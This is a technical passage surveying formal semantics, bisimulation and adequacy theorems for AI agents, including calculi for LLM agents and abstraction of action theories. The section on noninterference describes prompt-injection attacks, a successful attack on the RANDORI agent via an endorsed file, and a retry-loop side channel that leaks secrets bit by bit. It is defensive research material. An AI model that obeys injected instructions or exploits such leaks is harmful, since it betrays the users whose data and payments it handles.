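ρ_X : Σ(X × F(X)) → F(Σ*X).

The functions take a construct applied to arguments, each paired with its possible next steps, and return the next steps of the whole term. They must also be natural in X, meaning that renaming the arguments before applying the rules has the same effect as renaming them afterwards. This excludes a rule under which dry(s) deletes files if the source code of s contains a certain comment.

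Turi and Plotkin show that, for labelled transition systems with finitely many labels, such natural transformations correspond exactly to sets of GSOS rules with finitely many rules for each construct and label. This gives another explanation of why GSOS constructs preserve bisimilarity. *Higher-order bialgebraic semantics* (2024) summarises the general result that behavioural equivalence is a congruence because the map from programs to behaviours preserves the constructs.

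### Programs that receive other programs

This framework does not cover languages such as PCF, in which programs can receive other programs as inputs. *Towards a Higher-Order Bialgebraic Denotational Semantics* (Goncharov, Peressotti and colleagues, 2026) extends it to such languages. The type of machine becomes F(X, Y), where X contains the possible inputs and Y the possible next states. In a machine made of programs, X and Y are both the set of programs.

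A final coalgebra usually no longer exists. Suppose programs x and y run forever and program z has stopped, and a function maps x to x but maps both y and z to z. A final coalgebra would have to identify x and y, since they behave alike. The function's denotation would then have to send this single object both to "runs forever" and to "has stopped". This contradiction arises because the function treats inputs with the same behaviour differently, much as an observer that reads source code does.

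Goncharov and colleagues replace the final coalgebra with a "locally final" one. This is a set Z of behaviours whose inputs also come from Z, and it is final among machines that take their inputs from Z. But their adequacy theorem is more general and holds for every bialgebra of the language. The proof again uses uniqueness:

1. Let ⟦p⟧ be the denotation of program p in some bialgebra X. Programs form the initial bialgebra, so the map from p to ⟦p⟧ preserves transitions as well as constructs.
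2. An observer supplies programs as inputs, while X expects elements of X. We can turn X into a machine that accepts programs by first replacing each input program with its denotation.
3. Machines that accept programs as inputs have a final coalgebra, by assumption. There is exactly one homomorphism b from the machine in step 2 to it.
4. Taking denotations and then applying b gives a homomorphism from programs to this final coalgebra. There is only one such homomorphism, the map *beh* that sends each program to its behaviour. Hence beh(p) = b(⟦p⟧).

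If ⟦p⟧ = ⟦q⟧, then beh(p) = beh(q), so the denotation determines the behaviour. The theorem does not imply full abstraction, because the denotation may also contain information that does not affect behaviour.

The theorem presupposes a bialgebra, and a useful one can be hard to construct. Goncharov and colleagues show how to obtain one from a locally final coalgebra if the rules are "relatively flat". This requires ranking the constructs so that each step leads to a term made of lower-ranked constructs, except that the outermost construct may keep its rank. Unbounded recursion typically violates this condition. For instance, the rule that takes Y e to e (Y e) leaves Y inside the new term. For untyped languages, which can express recursion, Goncharov and colleagues use a guarded construction in which recursive uses refer to later steps.

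The theorem can also use a finer notion of behaviour than an ordinary observer needs. In the paper's main example, a typed functional language, equivalent programs must match each other's internal steps one by one, so two functions that return the same results after different numbers of steps count as different. The standard model of PCF ignores such differences. For an observer who cannot count steps, programs with equal denotations in the paper's model are still equivalent, but many equivalent programs have different denotations.

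### From a description to what an observer sees

A developer might claim that the description of an agent fixes what the agent does. With an adequacy theorem, the argument runs as follows:

1. The description has exactly one denotation.
2. The semantics is adequate.
3. The running system follows the operational rules.
4. The observer sees only the outputs that the semantics treats as observable.

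Therefore, the observer cannot distinguish the running system from any other system that correctly runs a description with the same denotation.

An ambiguous description violates premise 1. For example, "Delete the file when the user confirms a request" does not specify what happens after r, n, y. The refusal might cancel the request, or the later yes might still confirm it. Two developers could therefore follow the same description and build agents that behave differently. Writing the description in a formal language removes the ambiguity, though the developer may still formalise the wrong reading.

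A semantics that leaves out too much violates premise 2. Suppose an agent's denotation is the set of outputs it can ever give. P and the memoryless assistant then both denote {ask, delete, noop}, although only the memoryless one deletes a file when the first input is y. Schlapbach's translation between tool protocols had the same defect, because it dropped the flag that determines whether a service needs approval.

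Premise 3 concerns the running system. It fails if a developer proves that Q is equivalent to P but deploys the faulty Q* by mistake, because the proof is still valid but does not apply to Q*. It also fails if the software maps "yes, but not the photos" to y when it should be n under the specification, or if a server's cache changes a model's output and the rules omit the cache.

The last premise fails when an observer can see something the semantics does not record, such as the bill for an agent's private model calls. Adding the cost to the observable output restores the premise, but the developer then has to prove adequacy again for the new semantics.

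Only premise 2 is purely a theorem about the language, and one proof covers every agent written in that language. The other premises need checking for each description and deployment. This checking is particularly important for agents built on language models, because a calculus may take the model's answers as given.

### Complete and partial specifications

The complete specification of the deletion assistant is this:

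- Answer r with ask.
- Answer y with delete exactly when the previous input was r.
- Answer everything else with noop.

There is no previous input at the start, so an initial y gets noop. This determines one output for each history, and the resulting function is β₀.

Any deterministic machine M that meets the specification from its initial state has the behaviour β₀. M is therefore bisimilar to P started in p0, because deterministic machines with equal behaviour are bisimilar. The same holds for a machine with several possible next states if it answers every input and every possible answer obeys the specification. The bisimulation relates each state the machine can reach after a history w to the state P reaches after w.

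The specification fixes behaviour only up to bisimilarity. M may have two states or two million, and its unreachable states may behave in any way. M may also contain a language model, if someone can show that the model's answers always satisfy the three clauses.

Many agents satisfy the weaker rule "delete only on y directly after r", including one that always answers noop, because the rule never requires a deletion and leaves the choice between ask and noop open. For histories of at most two inputs, the rule allows three outputs after r, y and two after each of the other eleven histories. This gives 3 × 2¹¹ = 6,144 different behaviours on these twelve histories alone, while the complete specification allows one. Requiring a deletion after r, y excludes the agent that never deletes but still leaves 2,048 behaviours.

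The weaker rule is unambiguous, since one can take its denotation to be the set of all behaviours that satisfy it. Premise 1 therefore holds for the rule, but the rule still does not fix what an agent does. The four-premise argument applies to a description that a system *runs*, such as a program. An agent runs some program that satisfies the weaker rule, not the rule itself, and two such programs can have different denotations.

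Even a program can leave some of its behaviour undetermined. For the hesitant assistant, adequacy determines which answers are possible after r, y, but not which one the user will get.

### Characteristic formulas

A complete specification can also be a logical formula. In *Characteristic Formulae for Fixed-Point Semantics* (2009), Aceto, Ingolfsdottir and Sack define a characteristic formula of a process as one that holds for exactly the processes bisimilar to it. They trace the idea to Graf and Sifakis, who constructed such formulas for CCS terms without recursion, using an equivalence that takes account of silent steps.

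Plain Hennessy-Milner logic has no characteristic formula for P, because each formula describes only a limited number of steps. A formula that describes k steps cannot distinguish P from an agent that behaves like P for k inputs and then answers every y with delete. *Behavioral Specification Theories* (2020) gives a simpler example, a single state with one step back to itself, which also has no characteristic formula in this logic.

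The remedy is to let formulas refer to themselves. For P we need two variables, X₀ for states that behave like p0 and X₁ for states that behave like p1:

X₀ = ⟨r/ask⟩X₁ ∧ ⟨y/noop⟩X₀ ∧ ⟨n/noop⟩X₀ ∧ [r/ask]X₁ ∧ [y/noop]X₀ ∧ [n/noop]X₀ ∧ N₀

X₁ = ⟨r/ask⟩X₁ ∧ ⟨y/delete⟩X₀ ∧ ⟨n/noop⟩X₀ ∧ [r/ask]X₁ ∧ [y/delete]X₀ ∧ [n/noop]X₀ ∧ N₁

N₀ and N₁ forbid the other six of the nine possible labels in each state. For example, N₀ contains [y/delete]false. The parts with ⟨ ⟩ require the agent to match every step of P, and the parts with [ ], together with N₀ and N₁, require P to match every step of the agent. These are the two conditions in the definition of bisimulation.

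We interpret X₀ and X₁ as the largest sets of states that satisfy both equations. The smallest sets would be empty, because a state can enter X₀ or X₁ only if its r/ask step leads to a state already in X₁. For the rewritten assistant Q, the sets {q0} and {q1, q2} satisfy the equations, so q0 satisfies X₀. In the faulty Q*, the state q2′ answers n with delete, which N₁ forbids, so q2′ is not in X₁. Then q1′ is not in X₁ either, because its r/ask step leads to q2′, and q0′ is not in X₀, because its r/ask step leads to q1′.

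Aceto and colleagues prove that this method works for any relation defined as the greatest fixed point of a monotonic function F, if the equations express F correctly. Each assignment of sets of states to the variables corresponds to a relation that pairs s with q whenever s is in the set assigned to X_q. Applying the equations once to the sets has the same effect as applying F once to the relation, so the largest solution of the equations corresponds to the greatest fixed point of F. For bisimulation, this fixed point is bisimilarity.

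A developer can therefore give a model checker, a program that tests whether a machine satisfies a formula, the characteristic formula of P. A finite control program passes exactly when it is bisimilar to P. The weaker rule also has a formula in this logic. Writing ∗ for any output except delete, it is Y₀, where

Y₀ = [r/∗]Y₁ ∧ [y/∗]Y₀ ∧ [n/∗]Y₀ ∧ [r/delete]false ∧ [n/delete]false ∧ [y/delete]false

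Y₁ = [r/∗]Y₁ ∧ [y/∗]Y₀ ∧ [n/∗]Y₀ ∧ [r/delete]false ∧ [n/delete]false ∧ [y/delete]Y₀

These equations contain no ⟨ ⟩ operator, so they don't require the agent to be able to do anything. The agent that always answers noop passes this check, and so does one that has crashed and accepts no input.

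## Adequacy results for agents built on language models

Nobody can write out the transition table of a language model, so formal accounts of agents give rules for everything else and treat the model as an oracle, a component whose answers are taken as given. The resulting theorems are about the program around the model.

For example, suppose an assistant H uses a language model to classify each user message as r, y or n, treats any other answer from the model as n, and then follows the table of the deletion assistant P. P's table is enough to prove that, whatever the model does, H deletes a file only when the model has classified the previous message as r and the current one as y. But whether "yes, but not the photos" leads to a deletion depends on the model.

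Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, states results of this form for an architecture called Agentic Redux. Its agents can only propose changes, which a central checking function accepts or rejects. For example, two agents might share a budget of $100,000, with one allowed to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each agent sees only its own state, both could spend their amounts and together exceed the budget. The checking function compares each proposal with the shared budget, so it rejects the second one. Sterling's main theorems state that declared rules, such as the budget limit, always hold and that a log records every decision, even if the models hallucinate or an attacker writes their proposals. Both theorems also hold if the models never propose anything, so they don't guarantee that the system does anything useful.

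### A calculus with conversations

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define the LLMbda calculus, a small functional language for programs that talk to a model. A running program keeps a conversation, which is a list of messages. Four constructs act on it:

- send e evaluates e, turns the value into text and appends it to the conversation.
- recv draws an answer from the model given the conversation, appends it, parses it as an expression and runs that expression.
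- fork e runs e and then restores the conversation to what it was before.
- clear empties the conversation.

The abbreviation `@e` stands for `send e` followed by `recv`. Because `recv` runs the parsed answer, the model can write code that the agent executes.

One of the paper's examples extracts postcodes from three addresses. A long prompt explains the format of British postcodes, and three forked calls then handle one address each. Each call's context includes the explanation but not the other addresses. Combining fork with clear gives a quarantined call, which lets the model read an untrusted email without adding it to the main conversation.

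Each run has a trace, which is the list of answers it received, and a weight, which is the product of those answers' probabilities. An outcome consists of the final conversation and the returned value. For a given starting conversation, a program's denotation assigns each outcome a probability equal to the total weight of all runs that end in it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some runs may never finish or may stop with an error.

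### Running the interpreter on a random oracle

Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter for the calculus in the proof assistant Lean. The interpreter takes a program and an oracle o, where o(i, c) is the answer to call number i if the conversation at that point is c. They compare the oracle to a pre-printed answer book. For a fixed oracle, the interpreter is deterministic.

To model sampling, one fills in the whole book at random before the run, drawing the entry for each conversation independently from the model's distribution for that conversation. By the central correctness theorem, the probability that the denotation gives each outcome equals the probability that the interpreter ends in that outcome when run on a random book. The theorem requires the model's answer probabilities to sum to 1 for every conversation.

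A small program illustrates the theorem. It asks the model to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 and answer 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It then asks for a second flip and returns the sum of the two answers. Suppose the model follows these instructions exactly.

| Answers | Returned value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
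| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

The table is the program's denotation. The two runs with one head are separate outcomes because their final conversations differ.

The answer book gives the same numbers. The first call reads the entry for the conversation that contains only the first prompt. The second call reads one of two entries, depending on whether the first answer was 1 or 0. The answers are therefore 1, 0 exactly when the book has 1 in the entry for the first prompt alone and 0 in the entry for the conversation in which the first answer was 1, whatever the other entries contain. Since the entries are independent, the probability of drawing such a book is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

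If each call runs inside a fork, the final conversation is always empty, so the two runs with one head end in the same outcome, which has probability 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. Forking also shows why the book needs call numbers. If both forked calls used the same prompt, their conversations would be identical, and a book without call numbers would give the same answer twice, so the program could never return 1.

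Contextual equivalence in this calculus is relative to the model. The forked and unforked programs have different denotations, but a program cannot read its own conversation, which affects it only through later answers. The idealised coin-flipping model ignores the conversation, so no surrounding program could detect the difference. A surrounding program could detect it if the model could answer "how many heads so far?".

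The model can also read source code, like the observers discussed earlier. The send construct converts both data and functions to text, so a program can show a function's code to the model. The model can then give different answers for two functions that return the same results for every input.

### What the interpreter theorem covers

The interpreter theorem gives a limited form of adequacy. If two programs have the same denotation in a given starting conversation, the interpreter produces the same distribution of outcomes for both. This covers an observer who sees how complete runs end. The theorem does not by itself show that one program can replace the other inside a larger program, because Garby and colleagues define the denotation from whole runs instead of building it from the denotations of the program's parts.

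The theorem gives more support to the premise that the running system follows the operational rules, because it is about the Lean function that runs the agent. Usually, a developer proves something about rules on paper and then writes the software separately.

In the proofs, the network call to the model is an arbitrary fixed function, so the actual code that formats the conversation, sends a web request and returns the reply remains unverified. If the request fails, this code returns an error message, which the program treats as the model's answer. The probabilities also depend on each answer being an independent draw given the conversation. This would not hold if a server cache let one request affect the answer to another.

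### Noninterference as equivalence for a limited observer

An agent that reads an email may follow instructions hidden in it, an attack called prompt injection. The LLMbda calculus counters this by labelling data. A value can carry the label U (untrusted), S (secret), both or neither, and the result of an operation inherits the labels of the data it depends on. The conversation inherits the labels of the messages sent to it. Code the model writes runs under the labels of the conversation that produced it, so its results carry those labels too.

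An observer with a given clearance sees only values whose labels fall within that clearance. Two starting situations are indistinguishable to this observer if they differ only in data outside the clearance. Ideally, such situations would lead to the same distribution of visible results. This property, called noninterference, is a form of observational equivalence in which the program stays the same and the hidden data changes. For example, a customer without access to secrets could not tell whether the agent's account holds £10 or £10,000. Similarly, changing the text of an untrusted email would make no difference to an observer who sees only trusted data.

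The theorem is slightly weaker because the interpreter enforces the labels partly by stopping runs. In one example, the program first sends the model an instruction to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tries to send a second message that sets x to true. The interpreter stops the run to block this message, since it would reveal the secret through a public conversation. If the secret is false, the run continues, so anyone who can see whether the run stopped learns the secret.

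Garby and colleagues require the two distributions of visible results to be *compatible*, meaning that some third distribution, with a total of at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as each of the two does. Suppose the observer sees "yes" with probability 0.5 under one secret, and under another sees "yes" with probability 0.3 and "no" with probability 0.4. Otherwise, the run does not finish. These distributions are compatible because the third distribution can give 0.5 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no", for a total of 0.9. The theorem rules out a case where the observer sees "yes" with probability 0.7 under one secret and "no" with probability 0.7 under the other, because the third distribution would need a total of 1.4.

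If both runs always finish, compatible distributions are equal, so the theorem gives full equivalence for the limited observer. Otherwise, the statistical distance between compatible distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. But compatibility is not an equivalence relation. A program that never finishes is compatible with one that always returns "yes" and with one that always returns "no", but those two are not compatible with each other.

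The proof constructs the third distribution with a second semantics. This semantics skips any computation whose label exceeds the observer's clearance and returns a dummy value instead. Garby and colleagues prove three facts about it:

- It gives every visible result at least as much probability as the real semantics does.
- It gives the same distribution for any two indistinguishable starting situations.
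- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The distribution it produces is therefore a common upper bound for the two real ones.

The allowance for stopped runs is a problem if an attacker can rerun a program many times. CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection, has a retry loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Each attempt reveals whether the security policy blocked it, so an attacker can extract a secret one bit at a time. An agent written entirely in LLMbda has to keep its retry loop inside the calculus, where labels carry over from one attempt to the next.

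### Assumptions and an attack that succeeds

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. LLMbda therefore has an endorse construct that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Endorsing data removes the protection against untrusted influence, but by a second theorem, secrets stay protected whatever the program endorses.

Both theorems hold for any model, including one that an attacker fully controls. They still require the developer to label data sources correctly and make sensitive tools check labels before acting. They also assume that all data sources and tools are part of the program. The banking tools in the paper's experiments are functions written in the calculus, not connections to a bank.

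Lean has checked the proofs of the interpreter theorem, both noninterference theorems and their supporting lemmas, and these proofs use only Lean's standard axioms. They do not cover the network call or the Python code that connects the agent to the benchmark.

The experiments used RANDORI, an agent written in LLMbda, on the banking tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. Three models, 16 tasks, nine attacks per task and three repetitions gave 1,296 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in two of them. In about two thirds of the runs, the attack was easy to resist because it needed tool calls that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The remaining 423 runs are a better test of the labels.

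Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay according to the instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced those instructions, and the agent endorsed the file's contents and paid. This did not contradict any theorem, since the program had explicitly marked the attacker's text as trustworthy.

### Types and bounded loops

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, presents a typed calculus for agent configurations, the files in which developers specify an agent's model, prompt, tools and limits. Its terms include model calls, tool calls, branching, memory and bounded loops. A loop fixₙ e runs for at most n rounds according to two rules:

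fix₀ e v → v

fixₙ e v → e (λx. fixₙ₋₁ e x) v, for n > 0

The loop body e receives the current input v and a copy of the loop with one fewer round available. It can call this copy to continue, or return a result to stop. A common use is the ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools.

Liu proves type safety, meaning that a well-typed program produces a value of the expected type or fails at a check that the developer wrote. Models in the calculus map strings to strings, so for many agents type safety guarantees little more than that any result is a string. If P and the memoryless assistant each took the whole input history as a string and returned a string, they would have the same type even though they behave differently.

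The termination theorem states that a loop stops after at most n rounds if every model and tool call returns. The printed proof assumes that the body calls the loop at most once per round, but the types do not enforce this. The body λs. λx. s (s x) is well typed but calls the loop twice per round, so with n = 20 the loop takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 rounds to stop. An ordinary ReAct loop calls itself once per round, so the bound applies to it.

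An adequacy result must show that two agents behave alike, which type safety and termination do not. An agent that always returns the empty string is type-safe and terminates, but it behaves differently from a type-safe, terminating agent that does useful work.

Liu's laws for pipelines come closer. If a, b and c are agents that run one after another, running (a, b) and then c gives the same result on every input as running a and then (b, c). This holds whatever the models answer. Liu also suggests that a chain of two agents may be equivalent to one agent with a combined prompt. That cannot be a general law, because an arbitrary oracle can return any answer to the combined prompt.

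The core proofs consist of 1,519 lines in Coq, another proof assistant, with 42 theorems and no steps left unproved. They cover models at temperature zero and treat every model or tool call as a function that always returns one answer. The proofs therefore don't cover timeouts or the variation between runs that batching can cause.

### From configuration files to running agents

A theorem about terms of λ_A applies to a deployed agent only if the agent's configuration file is translated correctly into λ_A. Proving this would require a formal semantics for configuration files, and Liu notes that none exists. The paper relies instead on 125 tests and eight common agent patterns, run with real model calls. All passed, but 60 of the tests check basic operations such as "and", "or" and adding one. Liu claims that the translated agents also match the original frameworks, but describes the tests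 as comparing results with expected answers, not with parallel runs of those frameworks.

The paper also gives two accounts of what happens when no rounds remain. In its overview, fix₀ fails, but under the rule above, it returns the current input as if it were the result. A user would see an error message in the first case and possibly an unfinished draft in the second. Anyone proving the translation adequate would have to establish which of these the deployed agent does.

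Liu used the calculus to build a tool that checks configuration files for missing parts, and ran it on 835 files from GitHub. The tool reported at least one error in 786 of them, or 94.1 percent. Some reported errors may be false, so this does not show that 94 percent of the agents were broken. The next table shows the tool's precision, the share of reported errors that were real.

| Sample of reported errors | Configuration file only | File and Python code |
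|---|---|---|
| 50, excluding the CrewAI framework | 54% | 96% |
| 175, including CrewAI | 51% | 100% |

In the smaller sample, 23 of the 50 reported errors were false alarms because the missing part was in Python code or an environment variable. Reading the Python code removed 22 of them. The 100 percent figure is less convincing than it looks, because Liu relied on general knowledge of the framework for CrewAI agents instead of inspecting each file. In a separate test, the tool found all 42 faults that the experimenter had introduced into working configurations and raised no false alarms on the originals.

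The false alarms are the most informative result about equivalence because they show that a configuration file often describes only part of an agent. Two agents with identical files can behave differently if their Python code differs, so comparing the terms translated from the files would not establish that the agents are equivalent.

### Agents as concurrent processes

λ_A represents two agents running in parallel as a pair of results and does not record the order of their actions. Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, instead describes work as a collection of labelled actions with a partial order that specifies which actions must come before others. A group of actions with no order among them is called a step.

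Wang uses step bisimulation, which matches sets of simultaneous actions instead of single actions. It therefore distinguishes an agent that can read two files at the same time from one that reads them one after the other, in either order. Ordinary bisimulation, which matches one action at a time, would treat these agents as the same.

The framework divides an agent's work into two phases. In the "intelligence phase", the user and the language model produce a workflow, and in the "execution phase", the agents carry it out. This fits an agent like RANDORI, which writes its plan before it accesses real data. It fits a ReAct agent less well, because the model receives each tool result before it chooses the next action. Wang acknowledges that frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen mix reasoning with execution. To describe these agents, a workflow would have to include model calls as actions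 and branch on the model's answers, but the label "call the model" does not determine what those answers are.

The permitted orderings are also restrictive. Suppose an agent fetches documents A and B, summarises A, and compares A with B. The summary needs only A, while the comparison needs both. No combination of sequential and parallel steps expresses exactly these dependencies. Wang treats a link between parallel branches as communication and, if the communication is synchronous, merges the two linked actions into one. Here, merging "fetch A" with "compare" would make the summary wait for B. In a deployed system that passes messages through a queue, the summary could start as soon as A arrived.

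For the intelligence phase, Wang breaks a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, into about twenty kinds of action, such as word embedding, multiplication and averaging. Transformers then form a category whose maps preserve the order of actions but may rename their labels. Isomorphic transformers therefore arrange their operations in the same way but can compute different functions, for example when "multiply by 2" in one is renamed "multiply by 3" in the other.

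### Replacing the model

Let B(E, o) be the behaviour of program E with oracle o. An adequacy theorem that covers every oracle would imply that if E and E′ have equal denotations, then B(E, o) = B(E′, o) for every o. A safety theorem shows that B(E, o) has some property for every o. Neither theorem establishes whether B(E, o) equals B(E, o′) for two different oracles o and o′.

For the assistant H, the difference can be large. With a model that classifies every message as n, H never does anything. With a model that alternates between r and y, H deletes a file after every second message, whatever the user writes. In both cases H deletes only after the classifications r and y, as its theorem guarantees.

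In a less extreme example, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 task runs with GPT-5.2, 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5 when it was not under attack. These differences are well within the margin of error, so they do not show which model is better. Both successful attacks occurred with GPT-5.2. The same noninterference theorems applied to all three versions.

Proving that an agent behaves the same when its model changes requires a further premise that compares the two models. In LLMbda, it is enough that both models have the same distribution of answers for every conversation the program can reach, because the program's denotation depends on the model only through these probabilities. Two different language models will almost never meet this condition exactly.

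## Relating a high-level specification to its implementation

The equivalences discussed so far compare agents that share a set of visible labels, but a specification and its implementation often use different labels. "Deliver the shipment" may be a single action in a specification, while the agent that carries it out has to unload the shipment and get a signature. The two descriptions may also record different facts. The specification may mention priority shipments, while the software stores the weather and whether a shipment is express. Weak bisimilarity allows extra silent steps but still requires the visible labels to match, so a comparison needs a mapping between the two vocabularies.

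### Mapping actions to programs

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) develops a framework for such mappings, first published in 2017 as *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories*. The framework describes an agent and its surroundings with two action theories, one high-level and one low-level. An action theory specifies facts about the initial situation, when each action is possible, and how each action changes the facts. It may leave some facts open, and a model of the theory is one way of settling all of them.

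In their example, an agent has to take shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. The high-level theory has a route A from the warehouse to a location L2, and routes B and C from L2 to the café. Priority shipments may not take route B, but the theory does not specify whether shipment 123 has priority. The low-level theory has individual roads, one of them closed, and a stop halfway along each route (L1 on A, L3 on B and L4 on C). The agent may not drive to L3 in bad weather or with an express shipment. The weather is good, and shipment 123 is express.

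A refinement mapping translates each high-level action into a low-level program and each high-level fact into a low-level condition:

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| take route A from o to d | take some road from o to L1, then some road from L1 to d |
| deliver | unload, then get a signature |
| the shipment has priority | the weather is bad or the shipment is express |
| the shipment is delivered | the shipment is unloaded and signed for |

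Programs may leave choices open, such as which road to take. They are written in ConGolog, a programming language for agents.

The next step is to compare a high-level model with a low-level one. A situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. A relation between the situations of the two models is an m-bisimulation, where m is the mapping, if the following holds whenever it relates s to t:

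- Each high-level fact is true in s exactly when its translation is true in t.
- If a high-level action is possible in s, its program can run to completion from t and reach a situation related to the one the action leads to.
- If the program of a high-level action can run to completion from t, the action is possible in s, and it leads to a situation related to the one the program reaches.

A high-level action has only one result in a given situation, so the last condition requires all completed runs of its program to leave the same high-level facts true. If two roads led from the warehouse to L1, the agent could take either one without changing anything the high-level theory describes.

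The relation covers only the situations before and after a whole program, so no high-level situation has to correspond to the moment when the agent has unloaded the shipment but does not yet have a signature. If the recipient walks away at that moment, the high-level theory has no description of what happened. A developer who cares about interrupted deliveries would have to make unloading and signing separate high-level actions.

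### Sound and complete abstraction

Each theory can have many models. The high-level theory is a *sound* abstraction of the low-level theory if every low-level model has an m-bisimilar high-level model, and a *complete* abstraction if every high-level model has an m-bisimilar low-level model.

The theory with routes is sound but not complete. In some of its models, shipment 123 is an ordinary shipment, and no low-level model matches these, because the shipment is express. Adding a full list of the routes and the fact that the shipment has priority makes the abstraction complete as well.

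Soundness lets a developer plan at the high level. If the high-level theory entails that a plan is executable and achieves a goal, the low-level theory entails that some way of carrying out the plan achieves the translated goal. For example, the plan "take route A, take route C, deliver" provably delivers the shipment, and one way to carry it out is to take roads a, b, f and g, unload, and get a signature.

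This does not always yield a definite list of low-level actions. Suppose two roads lead to L1 and the low-level theory entails that one of them is open, but not which. Every model then has an open road, but it is not the same road in all of them. If the low-level theory has a single model, the developer can always find a definite list by working through the high-level actions one at a time, without backtracking. With ten high-level actions and ten ways to carry out each, this means trying at most 100 programs instead of up to 10¹⁰ combinations.

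Soundness also means that if the high-level theory rules out a sequence of high-level actions, no low-level run can complete that sequence.

Conversely, completeness means that if the low-level theory proves that some way of carrying out a high-level plan achieves a goal, the high-level theory proves that the plan works. Without completeness, the high-level theory may not rule out plans that cannot succeed. In the example, it does not rule out the agent taking route A and then route B, although the low-level theory does.

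An abstraction that is complete but not sound is more dangerous. Banihashemi and colleagues give an example with two actions, A and B, whose effects and conditions depend on two facts, Q and R. At the low level, performing A while Q is true makes R true, and B is possible exactly when R is true. R is initially false, and Q may be true or false. The high-level theory assumes that Q is false and that B is never possible. It is complete because its only model matches the low-level model in which Q is false. But if Q is true, the agent can perform A and then B. If B deleted a customer's files, a developer could use the high-level theory to prove that the files were safe when they were not.

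To verify soundness, one does not have to build a bisimulation for every model. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that it is necessary and sufficient for the low-level theory to entail three things:

- The translations of all initial high-level facts are true.
- After any sequence of completed high-level actions, the translated precondition of each action is true exactly when its program can run to completion.
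- After any such sequence, the translated effects of each action correctly predict the high-level facts at the end of its program.

For the action "deliver", this means checking that a shipment at its destination can always be unloaded and signed for, and that it is both unloaded and signed for afterwards. The check is reliable only if the low-level theory is accurate, and the theory in this example leaves out recipients who refuse to sign.

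*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) keeps these definitions but has language models write the abstractions, which makes the check more important. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) concerns generalised planning, where one policy must solve a family of problems. If the abstraction is sound, a policy that solves the abstract problem translates into one that solves every problem in the family. The paper also defines *approximate* soundness, which requires soundness only on a finite set of problems, so the guarantee covers only those problems.

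### Reading a low-level log in high-level terms

A manager cannot always tell from an agent's log which high-level actions the agent has performed. If one high-level action can be carried out by the low-level action C or D, and another by D or E, a log that contains only D fits both.

Banihashemi and colleagues give conditions that guarantee that a sequence of low-level steps corresponds to at most one sequence of high-level actions. A run of one high-level action must not be the same as, or the beginning of, a run of a different one. A completed run of an action must not be extendable into a longer run of the same action, and every run must contain at least one low-level step.

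In the shipment example, a log with roads a and b means that the agent has taken route A and is at L2. Under the high-level theory, the agent might take route B or C next and cannot deliver yet. In fact, it cannot complete route B because the shipment is express. A report based on a sound abstraction can include actions that the agent cannot complete, but it will not exclude any that the agent can.

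### When the environment decides the outcome

In this framework, the agent makes every choice. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, extend it to actions whose outcome the agent does not control. They split each action into the agent's part and a reaction by the environment. The mapping then needs two programs for each high-level action, one that describes what the agent does and one that also specifies which low-level outcomes count as which high-level reaction. Every completed run of the agent's program must correspond to some high-level reaction, and vice versa.

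One example is a car that may get a flat tyre on any road. At the high level, "drive and try to fix" has three possible reactions: no flat, a flat the agent has fixed, and a flat it cannot fix because there is no spare at the destination. At the low level, the agent drives, checks the tyre, and changes it if it is flat and there is a spare.

The agent starts at location 11 and has to reach 13. The shortest route goes through 12, which has no spare, so it is a *weak plan*, one that can succeed but depends on what the environment does. The route through 21, 31 and 22, which all have spares, is a *strong plan*, one that succeeds whatever the environment does. The strategy printed in the paper never completes this route, because it allows the agent to drive only to unvisited locations with a spare. Location 13 has none, so the agent would wait at 22 forever. Exempting the destination from the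 spare requirement fixes the strategy at both levels.

If the two models are m-bisimilar and the two programs are compatible, a high-level weak plan always has a low-level version that is also a weak plan. Strong plans require a further condition, because m-bisimulation only guarantees that *some* run of each program finishes. Suppose an agent's action "fetch the document" is implemented by a program that retries until a server replies. Some runs finish, but the server may never reply, so a strategy that is certain to succeed at the high level could get stuck fetching the document.

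Banihashemi and colleagues therefore require that whenever a high-level action can finish, the agent has a strategy that makes it finish no matter what the environment does. Under this condition, every high-level strong plan has a low-level version that is also a strong plan. The same holds for tasks written as programs without concurrency. The document agent would meet the condition if the number of retries were limited and the high-level action had "no reply" as a possible reaction.

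### Simulation in one direction

Many correctness proofs establish only a simulation, in which the specification can match every step of the implementation but not necessarily the reverse. This is enough to show that the implementation obeys the specification's prohibitions. For example, if the specification never deletes a file without a confirmation, the implementation never does either, because the specification would have to match that step.

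Simulation does not guarantee that an implementation does what its specification requires. An agent that takes no steps is simulated by every specification, since it has no steps to match. Bisimulation excludes this agent unless the specification also takes no steps, because the implementation must match the specification's steps too.

Model checkers use simulation when a system has too many states to examine. They build a smaller abstract model that can do everything the system can, and perhaps more. If a property of the form "on every run, …" holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the system. A violation in the abstract model may be spurious, so one such method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, checks whether the real system can reproduce it. Banihashemi and colleagues describe this method and contrast it with their own framework, in which a person designs the abstraction.

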